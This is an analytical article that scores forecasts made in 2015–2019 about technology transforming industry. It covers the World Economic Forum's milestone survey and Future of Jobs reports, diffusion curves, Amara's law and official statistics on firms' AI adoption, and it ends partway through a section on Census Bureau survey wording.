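# Forecasts made before the pandemic that technology would transform industry within about five years, and how they turned out

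## The forecasts of 2015–2019 and how to score them

In the five years before the COVID-19 pandemic, consultancies, technology companies, executives and academic researchers published many forecasts that machine learning would spread through ordinary firms, vehicles would drive themselves, and factories would run on networks of sensors. Many of these forecasts named a date about five years away. Those dates have passed, so readers can now compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison takes some care because forecasters meant quite different things when they wrote that a technology would "transform" an industry.

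### Who promised what

Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, gave the period its slogan, "the fourth industrial revolution". His essay *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Schwab, 2015), in the magazine Foreign Affairs, described a transformation larger and faster than anything people had lived through. A month later the Forum made the phrase the theme of its Davos meeting. His book of the same title (Schwab, 2016) listed the technologies involved, among them artificial intelligence, robotics, 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology and the Internet of Things (machines, sensors and appliances that send data over a network). Steam, then electricity and the assembly line, then computers had driven the first three revolutions. Schwab gave three reasons for counting a fourth: its pace was exponential, it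 combined many technologies at once, and it changed whole systems such as companies and countries. The book gave figures for how fast earlier technologies had spread, with the spindle taking almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe and the internet crossing the globe in under ten, but it was less exact about the future, saying for example that fully autonomous cars "could soon become a widespread reality".

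Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong* (2016) traced the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" to a 1940 text by Albert Carr about modern communications. Later writers applied it to atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information technology in 1984, each time claiming that the revolution was just beginning.

"Industry 4.0" is a narrower term, which Schwab dated to the 2011 Hannover Fair, a large industrial trade show. In the DFKI interview *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), Wolfgang Wahlster, founding director of that German AI research centre, dated it to a few months earlier. He and two colleagues were planning a government-backed research project on "cyber-physical production systems", factories where software and machinery constantly exchange data. At a meeting in Berlin in December 2010, they agreed that the name was too clumsy, and Wahlster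 suggested "Industrie 4.0", with the number styled like a software version. The three published an article under that name on 1 April 2011, and two days later Wahlster used it in a speech at the fair. Chancellor Angela Merkel used it in her own remarks the same day. The central idea was that an unfinished product would carry its own data and control its own route through the factory.

By 2019, firms that sold equipment and advice were using this vocabulary in their yearly trend lists. Cisco, the network equipment maker, called 2019 the fourth year of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. It expressed surprise that businesses were slow to adopt AI, but expected the lag to be short. Deloitte's *Technology, Media, and Telecommunications Predictions 2019* described machine learning as spreading from experts to any company with cloud access, and suggested that 5G could change nearly every industry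 that relies on connectivity. The World Economic Forum quantified the same expectations by surveying executives.

Three of the technologies need a short introduction.

- **Machine learning** is a way of making software in which a program works out patterns from example data, where older software followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand. A program that has processed many labelled X-rays, for instance, can estimate whether a new one shows a tumour.
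- **Nanotechnology** is the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. At that size a material can differ in strength, colour or conductivity from a larger piece of the same substance.
- **5G** is the fifth generation of mobile networks, which operators began to launch at scale in 2019. It offers higher speeds, room for more traffic and a shorter delay between sending a message and getting the answer: Deloitte put the average delay on 4G at about 60 milliseconds and expected 5G to fall below one in time.

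### Capability, product, adoption, impact

A forecast about a technology can be about any of four things. *Capability* is what the technology can do in a test or demonstration. A *product* is a version that customers can buy and rely on. *Adoption* is the share of possible users, whether firms, workers, vehicles or factories, that use it. *Impact* is a measured change in output, productivity, jobs or prices that comes from adoption.

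In an invented example, an analyst forecasts in 2017 that within five years software will inspect welds in car-parts plants as well as an experienced inspector does, suppliers will sell such systems, and half of all plants will use them. The analyst expects each of those plants to save 30% of its inspection costs, which would cut the industry's inspection costs by 15%. In 2018 a research group's software matches the inspectors on a set of test photographs, and in 2020 two suppliers release systems that work on a real production line. By 2022, only 12% of plants have bought one. Those plants still pay people to recheck every part the software rejects, so each saves only 10%. The industry's inspection costs have therefore fallen by 12% of 10%, or 1.2%, which is too little to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in wages and steel prices.

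The analyst was right, and early, about capability, but overestimated the impact by a factor of more than twelve because two shortfalls multiplied. In 2022, "AI now inspects welds as well as people" and "AI has not changed weld inspection" would both be fair headlines. Much of the argument about old forecasts is between people who have each seen only one of these two results.

Digital music is a real example of technology and demand arriving before the arrangements needed for legal sales. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) recounts how MP3 compression made it practical to send music across networks and the file-sharing service Napster proved that people wanted it, while licences, payment systems and the record companies' cooperation were still missing. A lasting legal market came only with Apple's iPod and iTunes, and later with streaming.

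### What makes a forecast checkable

To be scorable, a forecast needs a date, a threshold and a resolution rule, which states in advance how to decide whether the predicted event happened. Deloitte's chapter on 5G includes one forecast that meets this standard. Using figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, it predicted that 5G would make up 14% of the world's mobile connections in 2025, or 1.2 billion, excluding Internet of Things devices. The same chapter dated remote surgery and other uses that need very short delays to "2021 and beyond", which has no end date and so can never be proved wrong. Cisco's list includes a forecast that the Internet of Things would have an economic impact of $11 trillion by 2025. It has a date and a number but no rule for what counts as impact, so two honest judges could reach estimates trillions of dollars apart.

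Without a scoring rule set in advance, forecasters can also choose how to judge their own forecasts. In January 2011, the title of the German planners' project included the goal of making Germany the lead provider of cyber-physical systems by 2020. Asked ten years later whether Germany had achieved this, Wahlster said yes, arguing that every smart factory in the world contained German components. In *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0*, Kagermann and Wahlster (2022) made a similar claim about European components. Neither claim establishes which country is the lead provider. A rule set in 2011, such as requiring the largest share of world sales in a named product category, would have settled whether Germany met the goal.

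*Slippage* is the number of years by which an event came later than forecast, and it is negative if the event came early. An event forecast for 2021 that happened in 2024 has a slippage of three years. If an event was forecast for 2020 and still hasn't happened by the end of 2026, its slippage is at least six years. An average that includes only events that have happened is too low, because it omits the worst cases. Slippage should also be judged relative to the *horizon*, the time from when a forecast was made to the date it named. A slippage of three years is a much larger error on a five-year horizon than on a twenty-year one.

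The *Brier score* applies to forecasts that come with probabilities. For N yes-or-no questions it is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the score of someone always certain and always wrong, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Suppose two of five forecast events happen. A forecaster who gave each one 90% scores (2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.49, which is much worse than shrugging. One who gave each 40% scores 0.24. Few of the public forecasts of 2015–2019 carried probabilities, so the score is available only for a minority of them. Reading the rest as claims of certainty would be harsh on their makers, although plenty of them did write as if they were certain.

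### The diffusion curve

Adoption rarely climbs in a straight line. A few users try a technology first, others copy them, growth is fastest around the middle, and then it slows as fewer non-users remain. The usual description of this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, m is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. Growth per year equals k × s × (1 − s), so it depends on both the share who have adopted and the share who have not. If k is 0.6, adoption grows by about 3 percentage points a year when the share is 5%, and by 15 points a year when it is 50%.

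The formula rearranges to ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − m). The left side is −2.94 when s is 5% and zero when s is 50%, so rising from 5% to 50% takes 2.94 / k years. That is 4.9 years if k is 0.6 and 9.8 years if k is 0.3. A forecaster who observes a technology at 5% and assumes k is 0.6 when it is actually 0.3 will therefore expect it to reach 50% in half the time it really takes.

| Years after reaching 5% | Forecast (k = 0.6) | Actual (k = 0.3) |
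|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 51% | 19% |
| 10 | 96% | 51% |

The forecaster expects half of all users to have adopted the technology after five years, but only about 19% have. Adoption passes one half five years later, although the forecast looks like a plain failure at the first check. One wrong number produces the whole five-year error, which is as long as the original horizon.

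The forecaster could hardly have known better from the first year's data, in which the two paths differ by about two percentage points, less than the error of many business surveys. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of transport and climate policy, makes the general point that the speed of a logistic process becomes clear only with data from beyond the curve's midpoint; by then, the forecast is of little use.

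The simple formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of the subject, fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts, and let each area have its own starting date, slope and ceiling. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) notes how well the curves match adoption within each area. If a technology suits only 40% of firms, a forecast of 50% will never come true, and early figures cannot show whether the ceiling is low or growth is just slow. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, describes 35,000 curve fits on simulated data and warns that fitted curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure permits. It advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. A forecaster who extrapolates mechanically may therefore well guess too low.

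Another limitation is that k is an average over the whole process, as *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) points out, so it hides any change in speed. Measuring the time between two levels of adoption, such as 5% and 50%, doesn't require fitting the whole curve.

### Amara's law

People tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Most writers credit this remark to Roy Amara, for many years head of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, and call it Amara's law. Nobody seems to have found where it first appeared. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* includes a note from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo guessed that the original was in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, and added that Amara thought of it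 as an observation and was uneasy about having his name on it. People at the Institute were using the name by June 2001, when a colleague mentioned that they disagreed about the exact wording, in an email preserved in Atkins's *Amara's law* (2001).

No authoritative text defines how long the short run is. In a 1996 version recorded by the quotation site WIST (2023), Bill Gates said people overestimate change over two years and underestimate it over ten. Ridley thinks people expect too much of a technology's first ten years, too little of its first twenty, and about the right amount of its first fifteen. A five-year forecast therefore falls within Ridley's short run but between Gates's two periods.

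This looseness makes the law hard to refute, because anyone can say that a disappointing technology is still in its short run and that a successful one has reached its long run. The usual illustrations (steam, electricity, the internet) are also all technologies that succeeded, and the second half of the law is false for one that fizzled out. To test the law fairly, someone would have to collect dated forecasts as people made them, fix the two horizons beforehand, and record the direction of each error. The first half would fail if short-horizon forecasts put changes too early about as often as too late, and the second would fail if forecasts for fifteen or twenty years ahead also proved too high on average. Individual counterexamples are easy to find. Ridley quotes a seven-year forecast that was far too low, the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear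 that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine.

In macroeconomics, Halperin and Mazlish ran a test of roughly this kind on average survey expectations from 89 countries. Forecasters revised their expectations too little at horizons of a year or less, and too much at two years or more. That is closer to the reverse of Amara's pattern, though forecasting national economic statistics is very different from forecasting new technologies. For technology, Amara's law is best treated as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism. According to Digitopoly, engineers at first overlook the everyday obstacles to adoption, and later overlook how many small changes add up once users have overcome those obstacles.

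### How the cases were chosen

The eight cases that follow are the World Economic Forum's surveys of executives, machine learning in ordinary companies, radiology, self-driving vehicles, smart factories, connected devices and industrial 5G, nanotechnology, and AI researchers' forecasts about their own field. Each has published forecasts from before the pandemic and later evidence to check them against. Together they cover all four kinds of claim. The AI researchers' forecasts are included partly because progress came sooner than expected, and choosing only technologies that arrived late would have biased the results.

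The eight forecasts are not a random sample. A forecast usually becomes famous because it was bold, and stays famous if it failed embarrassingly. Hardly anyone remembers the 14% forecast for 5G. Choosing by fame therefore makes forecasters look worse than they are. But people also seldom revisit forecasts about forgotten technologies, which makes forecasters look better. The number of hits among the eight is therefore no guide to the *base rate*, which is how often forecasts of the same kind have come true. Estimating that takes a larger and more systematic collection, such as the one by Fye and coworkers cited in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), in which 38–39% of technology forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded.

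## World Economic Forum surveys of executives, 2015–2025

In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives when they expected 21 milestones, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver. Since 2016 it has also published the *Future of Jobs* reports, in which large employers say how they expect work to change over the next few years. From 2018 these reports included estimates of the share of work done by machines. Most of the dates in the survey and the reports have now passed.

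### The 21 milestones of 2015

In March 2015 a World Economic Forum council on the future of software sent a questionnaire to executives and experts in information and communications technology, and 816 replied. *Deep Shift* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reported the results that September. For each milestone, respondents chose a range of dates, from "it has already happened" to more than 20 years away, or answered "never". The Forum published the share who expected the milestone by 2025 and an average date. The respondents were largely judging their own industry's prospects, and the council's chair headed BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies.

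The press treated the answers as a description of life in 2025. Quartz's *Survey* opened by imagining a reader answering an implanted iPhone while riding in a self-driving car to a robot-run pharmacy. It also misreported one threshold, saying that respondents expected "only" 5% of consumer products to be 3D-printed, although the Forum had asked them when the share would reach 5%.

| Milestone | Expected it by 2025 | Average date | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
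|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear internet-connected clothes | 91.2% | 2022 | No: a niche product |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | 2018 | No: a quarter of people were offline |
| 1 trillion sensors online | 89.2% | 2022 | No: connected devices numbered in the tens of billions |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | 2021 | Arguable |
| 10% of reading glasses online | 85.5% | 2023 | No: smart glasses sold in the millions, ordinary ones in the billions |
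| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | 2023 | No: about 74% of people were online |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | 2022 | Arguable |
| First government replaces its census with big-data sources | 82.9% | 2023 | Arguable |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | 2023 | No |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 81.1% | 2025 | No: 3D printing made up well under 1% of manufacturing |
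| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | 2023 | No: fewer than that were online at all |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | 2024 | No: about 74% |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | 2026 | No: a few thousand robotaxis |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | 2024 | No |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | 2025 | No: auditors used AI tools but still ran and signed the audits |
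| First tax collected via a blockchain | 73.1% | 2023 | Arguable |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances | 69.9% | 2024 | No: mostly video |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | 2025 | No |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | 2026 | Arguable |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | 2027 | No: all crypto-assets were worth under 3% of GDP |
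| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | 2026 | Arguable |

Thirteen of the milestones are shares or quantities, and the world missed all thirteen, most of them by so much that the miss is clear without careful measurement. It came closest on the share of people with a digital presence. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that compiles internet statistics, estimated that 74% of people were online in 2025, which is six points short of the milestone if everyone online counts as having a digital presence.

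Internet access grew quickly, but more slowly than respondents expected. The Forum put access at 43% in 2015 and expected it to reach three quarters "in only a few years", which took about ten. On a logistic curve, the respondents' forecast of 90% by 2024 requires a steepness k of about 0.28. The actual rise from 43% to 74% in ten years implies a k of about 0.13, about half the forecast rate.

The survey report included evidence that its respondents' average date for smartphones might be too early. The Forum quoted a market forecast that smartphone use would rise from 28% of the population in 2013 to 59% in 2019. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% in 2027, four years after the respondents' average date.

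### Six milestones that depend on the wording

The other eight milestones are firsts, so a single example is enough to meet each one. No company sells an implantable phone, and no surgeon has transplanted a 3D-printed liver. Whether the remaining six have been met depends on how their terms are defined, because *Deep Shift* did not specify what would count.

- **Robotic pharmacist.** By 2011 robots at the University of California, San Francisco's medical centre were picking and packing patients' doses. None of them held a pharmacist's licence or advised a patient.
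- **Census.** Denmark compiled its whole 1981 census from government registers. That counts if registers are "big-data sources", and doesn't if the phrase means newer material such as phone records.
- **AI on a board.** Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that it had given an algorithm a seat on its board. The algorithm had no legal standing as a director.
- **Traffic lights.** Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, has more than 100,000 people and no traffic lights, since police officers direct the traffic by hand. The Forum had in mind a city where networked vehicles made the lights unnecessary.
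- **3D-printed car.** The American company Local Motors printed the body of a car, the Strati, at a trade show in 2014 but never mass-produced it. Some later production cars contain printed parts.
- **Blockchain tax.** From late 2018 Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin, which a payment company converted into dollars. The Forum's own discussion was about taxes built into the blockchain itself.

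Read strictly, therefore, none of the 21 predictions came true. A looser reading of the predictions about the pharmacist, the census, the car and the board member gives four hits, and adding the tax and the traffic lights gives six. But four of these six were arguably true before the questionnaire went out. Counting them as hits would credit respondents with predicting things that had already happened, even though "it has already happened" was one of the possible answers. Only the predictions about the car and the tax arguably came true during the forecast period.

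The respondents don't seem to have distinguished much between a first example and mass adoption. On average, 79% expected each of the thirteen developments defined by a share or quantity to happen by 2025, against 74% for each of the eight firsts. Most of that difference comes from the AI board member; the other firsts average 78%. More respondents expected 10% of humanity to be wearing connected clothes than expected the first implantable phone to be on sale, though the clothes would require far wider adoption.

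### A Brier score for the survey

If each share is read as a probability, the respondents gave the 21 milestones an average chance of 77.3%, so they expected about 16 to happen. On the strict reading, none did. The Brier score is then the average of the squared shares, 0.61, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

Changing one outcome from 0 to 1 lowers the score by (2p − 1)/21, where p is the share for that milestone. Counting the pharmacist, the car or the census as a hit lowers the score by a little over 0.03 each, the tax by about 0.02 and the traffic lights by about 0.01. Counting the AI board member makes the score slightly worse, since most respondents did not expect one by 2025. The score is 0.52 if the pharmacist, car, census and board member count as hits, and 0.48 if all six do. A fairer version drops the four questions that were arguably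 settled by 2015 and counts the car and the tax as hits, which gives 0.57 on the remaining seventeen. All of these scores are much worse than the score from answering 50% to every question.

Respondents gave their best guess at a date without saying how confident they were, so the shares aren't really probabilities and can exaggerate how sure people were. If all 816 had thought a milestone 60% likely by 2025, all of them might have picked a date before then, and the published share would have been 100%. This could explain part of the poor score but probably not all of it, because the strict score would still have been 0.36 if the average respondent had given every milestone only a 60% chance. The milestones also overlap, since free storage, digital presence, smartphones and internet access all depend on how many people get online, so the survey tests perhaps a dozen separate beliefs rather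 than 21.

### What the average dates left out

The World Economic Forum excluded people who answered "never" when it calculated its average dates. This hardly affects the date for driverless cars, because 1% answered "never", but the share was 30.5% for an AI board member, 20.4% for GDP on blockchains and 18.6% for home appliances dominating internet traffic. The published date of 2026 for an AI board member is therefore the average answer of the 69.5% who expected there to be one.

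The Forum disclosed in an appendix that it had left "never" answers out of its average dates. It had considered replacing them with an arbitrary figure such as 50 years, but rejected this as less sound. The replacement would have moved the average date for the AI director from 2026 to about 2038, and for the home appliances from 2024 to about 2032. A median would have needed no arbitrary figure, because "never" can be ranked after every date. Only 45.2% of respondents expected an AI director by 2025, so the median date was later than that, though the published figures don't show by how much.

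The published average dates are a poor guide to what the typical respondent thought. They leave out answers of "never", which makes them earlier, while a few very late answers make them later. Driverless cars got an average date of 2026 although 78% of respondents expected them by 2025, presumably because a minority chose dates far in the future. Some of the published dates were still much too early. Respondents expected 90% of people to have unlimited free storage within three years, by 2018, but this still had not happened by the end of 2025, seven years later. Google even ended its unlimited free photo storage in 2021.

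### Machines' share of work

The second set of forecasts is more ordinary and came from people with more control over the result. For the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), 313 companies, represented mainly by their heads of human resources, estimated that machines accounted for 29% of the hours spent on work tasks and expected that share to reach 42% by 2022. The Forum's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), added that machines would perform more than half of current tasks by 2025.

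| Edition | Companies | Their employees | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 313 | 15 million | 29% | 42% by 2022, over half by 2025 |
| 2020 | about 300 | 8 million | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | over 14 million | 22%, and 30% shared with people | about a third, and about a third shared, by 2030 |

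In 2018, employers forecast that the share of work tasks done by machines would rise by 13 percentage points in four years, to 42%. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), it had risen by only about 5 points, to 34%. Employers surveyed for the 2023 report expected the share to reach 42% in 2027, five years later than first forecast. The Forum acknowledged that automation had also progressed at a different pace from what employers expected in 2020.

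In 2020, employers reported that machines did about 33% of work tasks, below the 35.5% that a straight line from 29% to 42% would have reached by then. Even so, the World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025* (2020) repeated that people and machines would do equal shares of the work by 2025. Zahidi (2020), who oversaw the reports, wrote that the workforce was automating faster than expected. Newspapers carried the forecast too, as in The Star's *Machines to 'do half of all work tasks by 2025'* (2020). Employers in 2020 expected the machines' share to rise 14 percentage points over the next five years. The 2023 edition showed a rise of one point.

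The pandemic is a weak explanation for the errors in these forecasts. It upset many plans made in 2018, but the Forum published its next forecast in October 2020, when it already knew about the pandemic and was arguing that the pandemic would speed up automation.

Employers surveyed in 2023 expected less automation of physical work than earlier respondents had, and more automation of reasoning, communicating and coordinating. In 2018 employers expected machines to do 28% of reasoning and decision-making by 2022; in 2023 they expected 35% by 2027. Their forecast for information and data processing rose from 62% by 2022 to 65% by 2027.

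### Why the 2025 figures cannot be compared

The forecasts for 2025 are hard to check because the World Economic Forum changed its question when it surveyed employers again just before that date. In the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers said that 47% of tasks were done mainly by people, 22% mainly by technology, and 30% by a combination of the two. They expected the three shares to be nearly equal by 2030. The Forum attributed 82% of the expected fall in the share done mainly by people to automation and the rest to closer collaboration between people and machines.

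Earlier editions had no category for work shared by people and machines, so employers had to divide it between the two themselves, and nobody knows how they did it. The machines' share fell from 34% in 2023 to 22% if none of the shared 30% counts as machine work. If all of it counts, the share rose to 52%, and the 2018 forecast of "more than half" came true. Neither change is believable over two years, and both come from the wording of the question.

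The new figures allow a rough check of the forecasts. The machine share reaches the 47% that employers forecast in 2020 only if five sixths of the work that people and technology did together (25 of 30 percentage points) is counted as done by machines. It passes one half only if more than nine tenths is counted that way. Dividing the shared work evenly gives 37%, slightly above the 2023 figure and well below both forecasts. The forecasts are therefore much more likely to have missed than not, though this is no longer certain.

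The new question is arguably better than the old one, because a clerk correcting a program's draft doesn't fit either of the original categories. The Forum could have asked both questions in one edition to show how answers to the old one correspond to answers to the new one.

### The jobs forecasts

The headline figures in these reports were usually about jobs. The first edition, announced in the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), surveyed companies with more than 13 million employees in 15 economies. It forecast that 7.1 million jobs would be lost and 2 million created, according to IZA World of Labor's *Five million jobs will be lost to machines by 2020, warns WEF*. Later editions gave much larger numbers and kept switching between net job losses and net gains.

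| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The editions cover different groups of workers, so their totals don't form a time series. In the 2023 edition, which covers 673 million jobs, employers expected to lose 12% of jobs and add 10%. In the 2025 edition, which covers about 1.18 billion, they expected to lose about 8% and add 14%. *Future of Work* (Turner, 2025) also reported the 2025 edition's totals.

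The World Economic Forum's 2018 forecast that 75 million jobs would be lost and 133 million gained was extrapolated from a survey of companies employing about 15 million people. The companies' answers implied a loss of 984,000 jobs and a gain of 1.74 million. The Forum applied those proportions to the International Labour Organization's estimates of non-agricultural employment, after adjusting for the share of people who work in large firms. Both results are about 76 times the figures for the sample. The Forum described the larger population as the world's large-firm workforce in its report, but as the large-firm workforce of the 20 economies in the survey in its press release. Anyone scoring the forecast would first have to choose between these two definitions.

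Statistical offices measure how many people have jobs, and some measure hiring and departures, but they do not record whether a job ended because of "a shift in the division of labour between humans, machines and algorithms". The 133 million new roles in the forecast are even harder to attribute to technology, because the Forum included jobs that would come from growing middle classes and changing populations.

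Total employment cannot show how many jobs machines displaced. The International Labour Organization estimated that the hours lost worldwide in 2020 equalled 255 million full-time jobs, more than three times the 75 million that the 2018 report expected machines to displace in four years. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) found that labour force participation was back near its 2019 level in most income groups. This recovery rules out a lasting collapse in work, which the 2018 report had not forecast, but it is compatible with 5 million, 75 million or 150 million displaced jobs, as long as new ones replaced them.

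The lists of growing and shrinking occupations have a similar problem. In 2018 the Forum listed general and operations managers as stable, growing and redundant, noting that demand differed between industries. That may well be true, but any outcome would be consistent with the forecast.

The measurable part of the forecast was employers' estimate that shrinking occupations would fall from 31% of their staff in 2018 to 21% by 2022, while newly emerging ones would grow from 16% to 27%. Counting staff in the same occupations at the same 313 companies in 2022 would have tested both predictions. The jobs forecast as published has to count as unresolved rather than wrong.

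### Were these forecasts at all?

The Forum presented its figures as predictions, so readers had reason to take them that way. The 2018 text does partly support the argument that employers were describing their plans, and that a plan which changes isn't a failed prediction. In it, the Forum referred to companies' "stated investment intentions" and cautioned that the results were not foregone conclusions. But it also called them "reasonable forecasts", and in the press release it told journalists what machines would do by 2025 without mentioning plans.

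The record looks little better if the survey answers are treated as plans rather than forecasts, since the companies then carried out about two fifths of what they planned. The respondents helped to run the companies that would decide whether to automate. They had only to report what their own company intended and could do, whereas an outside forecaster has to guess what hundreds of companies will do.

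Some of the answers look more like general enthusiasm for the listed technologies than actual plans. In 2018, 36% of the companies said they were likely or very likely to adopt quantum computing by 2022. Quantum computers were then experimental and had no proven commercial use, so few of those companies can have budgeted for one. The same enthusiasm may have raised the estimates for machines' share of work.

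A more serious objection is that the samples changed. The average firm surveyed (total employees divided by number of companies) had about 48,000 staff in 2018, 27,000 in 2020 and 14,000 in 2023, while the number of economies covered grew from 20 to 45. The World Economic Forum counted 55 economies in the 2025 edition. If smaller firms and firms in poorer countries automate less, the later samples would show a lower share even if every original company had met its forecast.

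The change of sample could account for the 2018 forecast's miss only if the original companies had reached 42% while the new sample reported 34%. It would then have lowered the figure by eight points, more than the whole five-point rise on record. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a change of sample. Part of the five-point rise could also come from surveying different firms. The figures were also only impressions. Few heads of human resources have measured what fraction of task hours machines perform, and people tend to stop noticing automation once it is routine, so two executives could disagree by five points about the same company.

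The expected increases are less affected by this problem, because in each edition the same companies gave both the current share and the forecast. The 2018 group expected a rise of 13 points in four years, and the 2020 group expected 14 points in five. The reported share rose by only four points between the 2018 and 2020 editions and by one between 2020 and 2023. Because two different groups of employers expected much faster change than the next survey recorded, the gap is hard to attribute to any one sample. The 2023 group's forecast, a rise of 8 points by 2027, is not yet due. The size of the shortfall remains uncertain, so the total rise of 5 points, against the 13 forecast in 2018, is best read as well under half of what was expected.

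Employers also reported similar plans to adopt particular technologies in surveys five years apart. In 2018, 73% of companies expected to adopt machine learning by 2022, and in 2023, nearly 75% expected to adopt AI by 2027. The two questions differ slightly, and some companies in the second group had surely started already, but the surveys did not record how many were using the technology.

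## Machine learning in ordinary companies

National statistics offices have counted how many firms use AI, so a forecast that managers made in 2017 can be checked.

### The managers' forecast

In spring 2017, the Boston Consulting Group and MIT Sloan Management Review, the magazine of MIT's business school, surveyed more than 3,000 executives, managers and analysts in 112 countries. *Reshaping Business With Artificial Intelligence* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2017) described the sample as readers of the magazine and "other interested parties", so it probably over-represented people who already followed AI.

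Respondents rated how much AI affected their organisation at the time and how much it would "five years from today". They rated the effects on processes and on offerings (products and services) separately, on a five-point scale. The researchers counted the top two points as a large effect.

| | Large effect in 2017 | Large effect expected within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Processes, all industries | 15% | 59% |
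| Offerings, all industries | 14% | 63% |
| Offerings, technology, media and telecoms | 20% | 72% |
| Offerings, public sector | 11% | 41% |

Only 5% of the survey's respondents said their organisation used AI extensively, and 18% said it used AI in some processes or offerings. Another 23% had pilot projects, and the remaining 54% had neither adopted nor piloted AI. About four in five respondents nevertheless expected AI to improve their organisation's productivity within five years. Most did not expect it to lead to staff cuts.

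SwissCognitive's *Putting Artificial Intelligence to Work* (2017), a repost of a BCG article, opens with the unqualified prediction that AI will have a major impact in all industries within five years. It cites the survey as evidence, although more than a third of the respondents had not forecast a large effect on their own organisation's offerings. Two years later, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning With AI* (2019), a report by the same partners, still described AI as "poised to become" a significant source of value.

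The forecast was for the spring of 2022, but it had no threshold, since each respondent decided what "a lot" meant. Adoption can serve as a minimum test, because AI can hardly have a large effect on what a company sells if the company doesn't use it. The forecast therefore implies that at least 63% of organisations like the respondents' would be using AI by 2022.

### What the statistics offices counted

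The US Census Bureau sent its 2018 Annual Business Survey to a far larger sample of 850,000 firms, and 69% replied. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed a question about which technologies each firm had used to produce goods or services during 2017. It counted five of these as AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that move materials around a site.

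After weighting the answers to represent more than four million firms, 5.8% of firms had used at least one of the five technologies, and only 2.9% had used machine learning. Another 1.1% were testing one of the technologies without yet using it in production, so a large rise in adoption was not imminent. The rate of use was about 12% in manufacturing and in the information sector, and about 4% in construction and retail. It reached 19% in doctors' offices. Voice recognition was especially common in health care, where it is used for dictation.

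Managers in the MIT–BCG survey reported an adoption rate four times as high in the same year. According to McElheran and colleagues, most consultancy surveys of the period found higher rates because they covered too many large companies, often publicly traded, and too few small ones. Most American firms with more than 5,000 employees did report some use of AI in 2017.

Europe has a longer series, which covers enterprises with at least ten employees. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports figures from the European Union's statistics agency showing that 7.7% of them used AI in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The definition of AI is broad. Ireland's statistics office, in CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*, counted systems that use methods such as text mining, machine learning or deep learning "to predict, recommend or make decisions", and its examples include chatbots and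 facial recognition. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that national rates in 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey covers 1.2 million businesses in rotation, each of which receives it about every twelve weeks. The Bureau has used three wordings so far, which Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, sets out in full:

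- **Until November 2025:** "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?"
- **From November 2025:** the same question, but about AI "in any of its business functions".
- **From October 2026:** the business-functions question again, but about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

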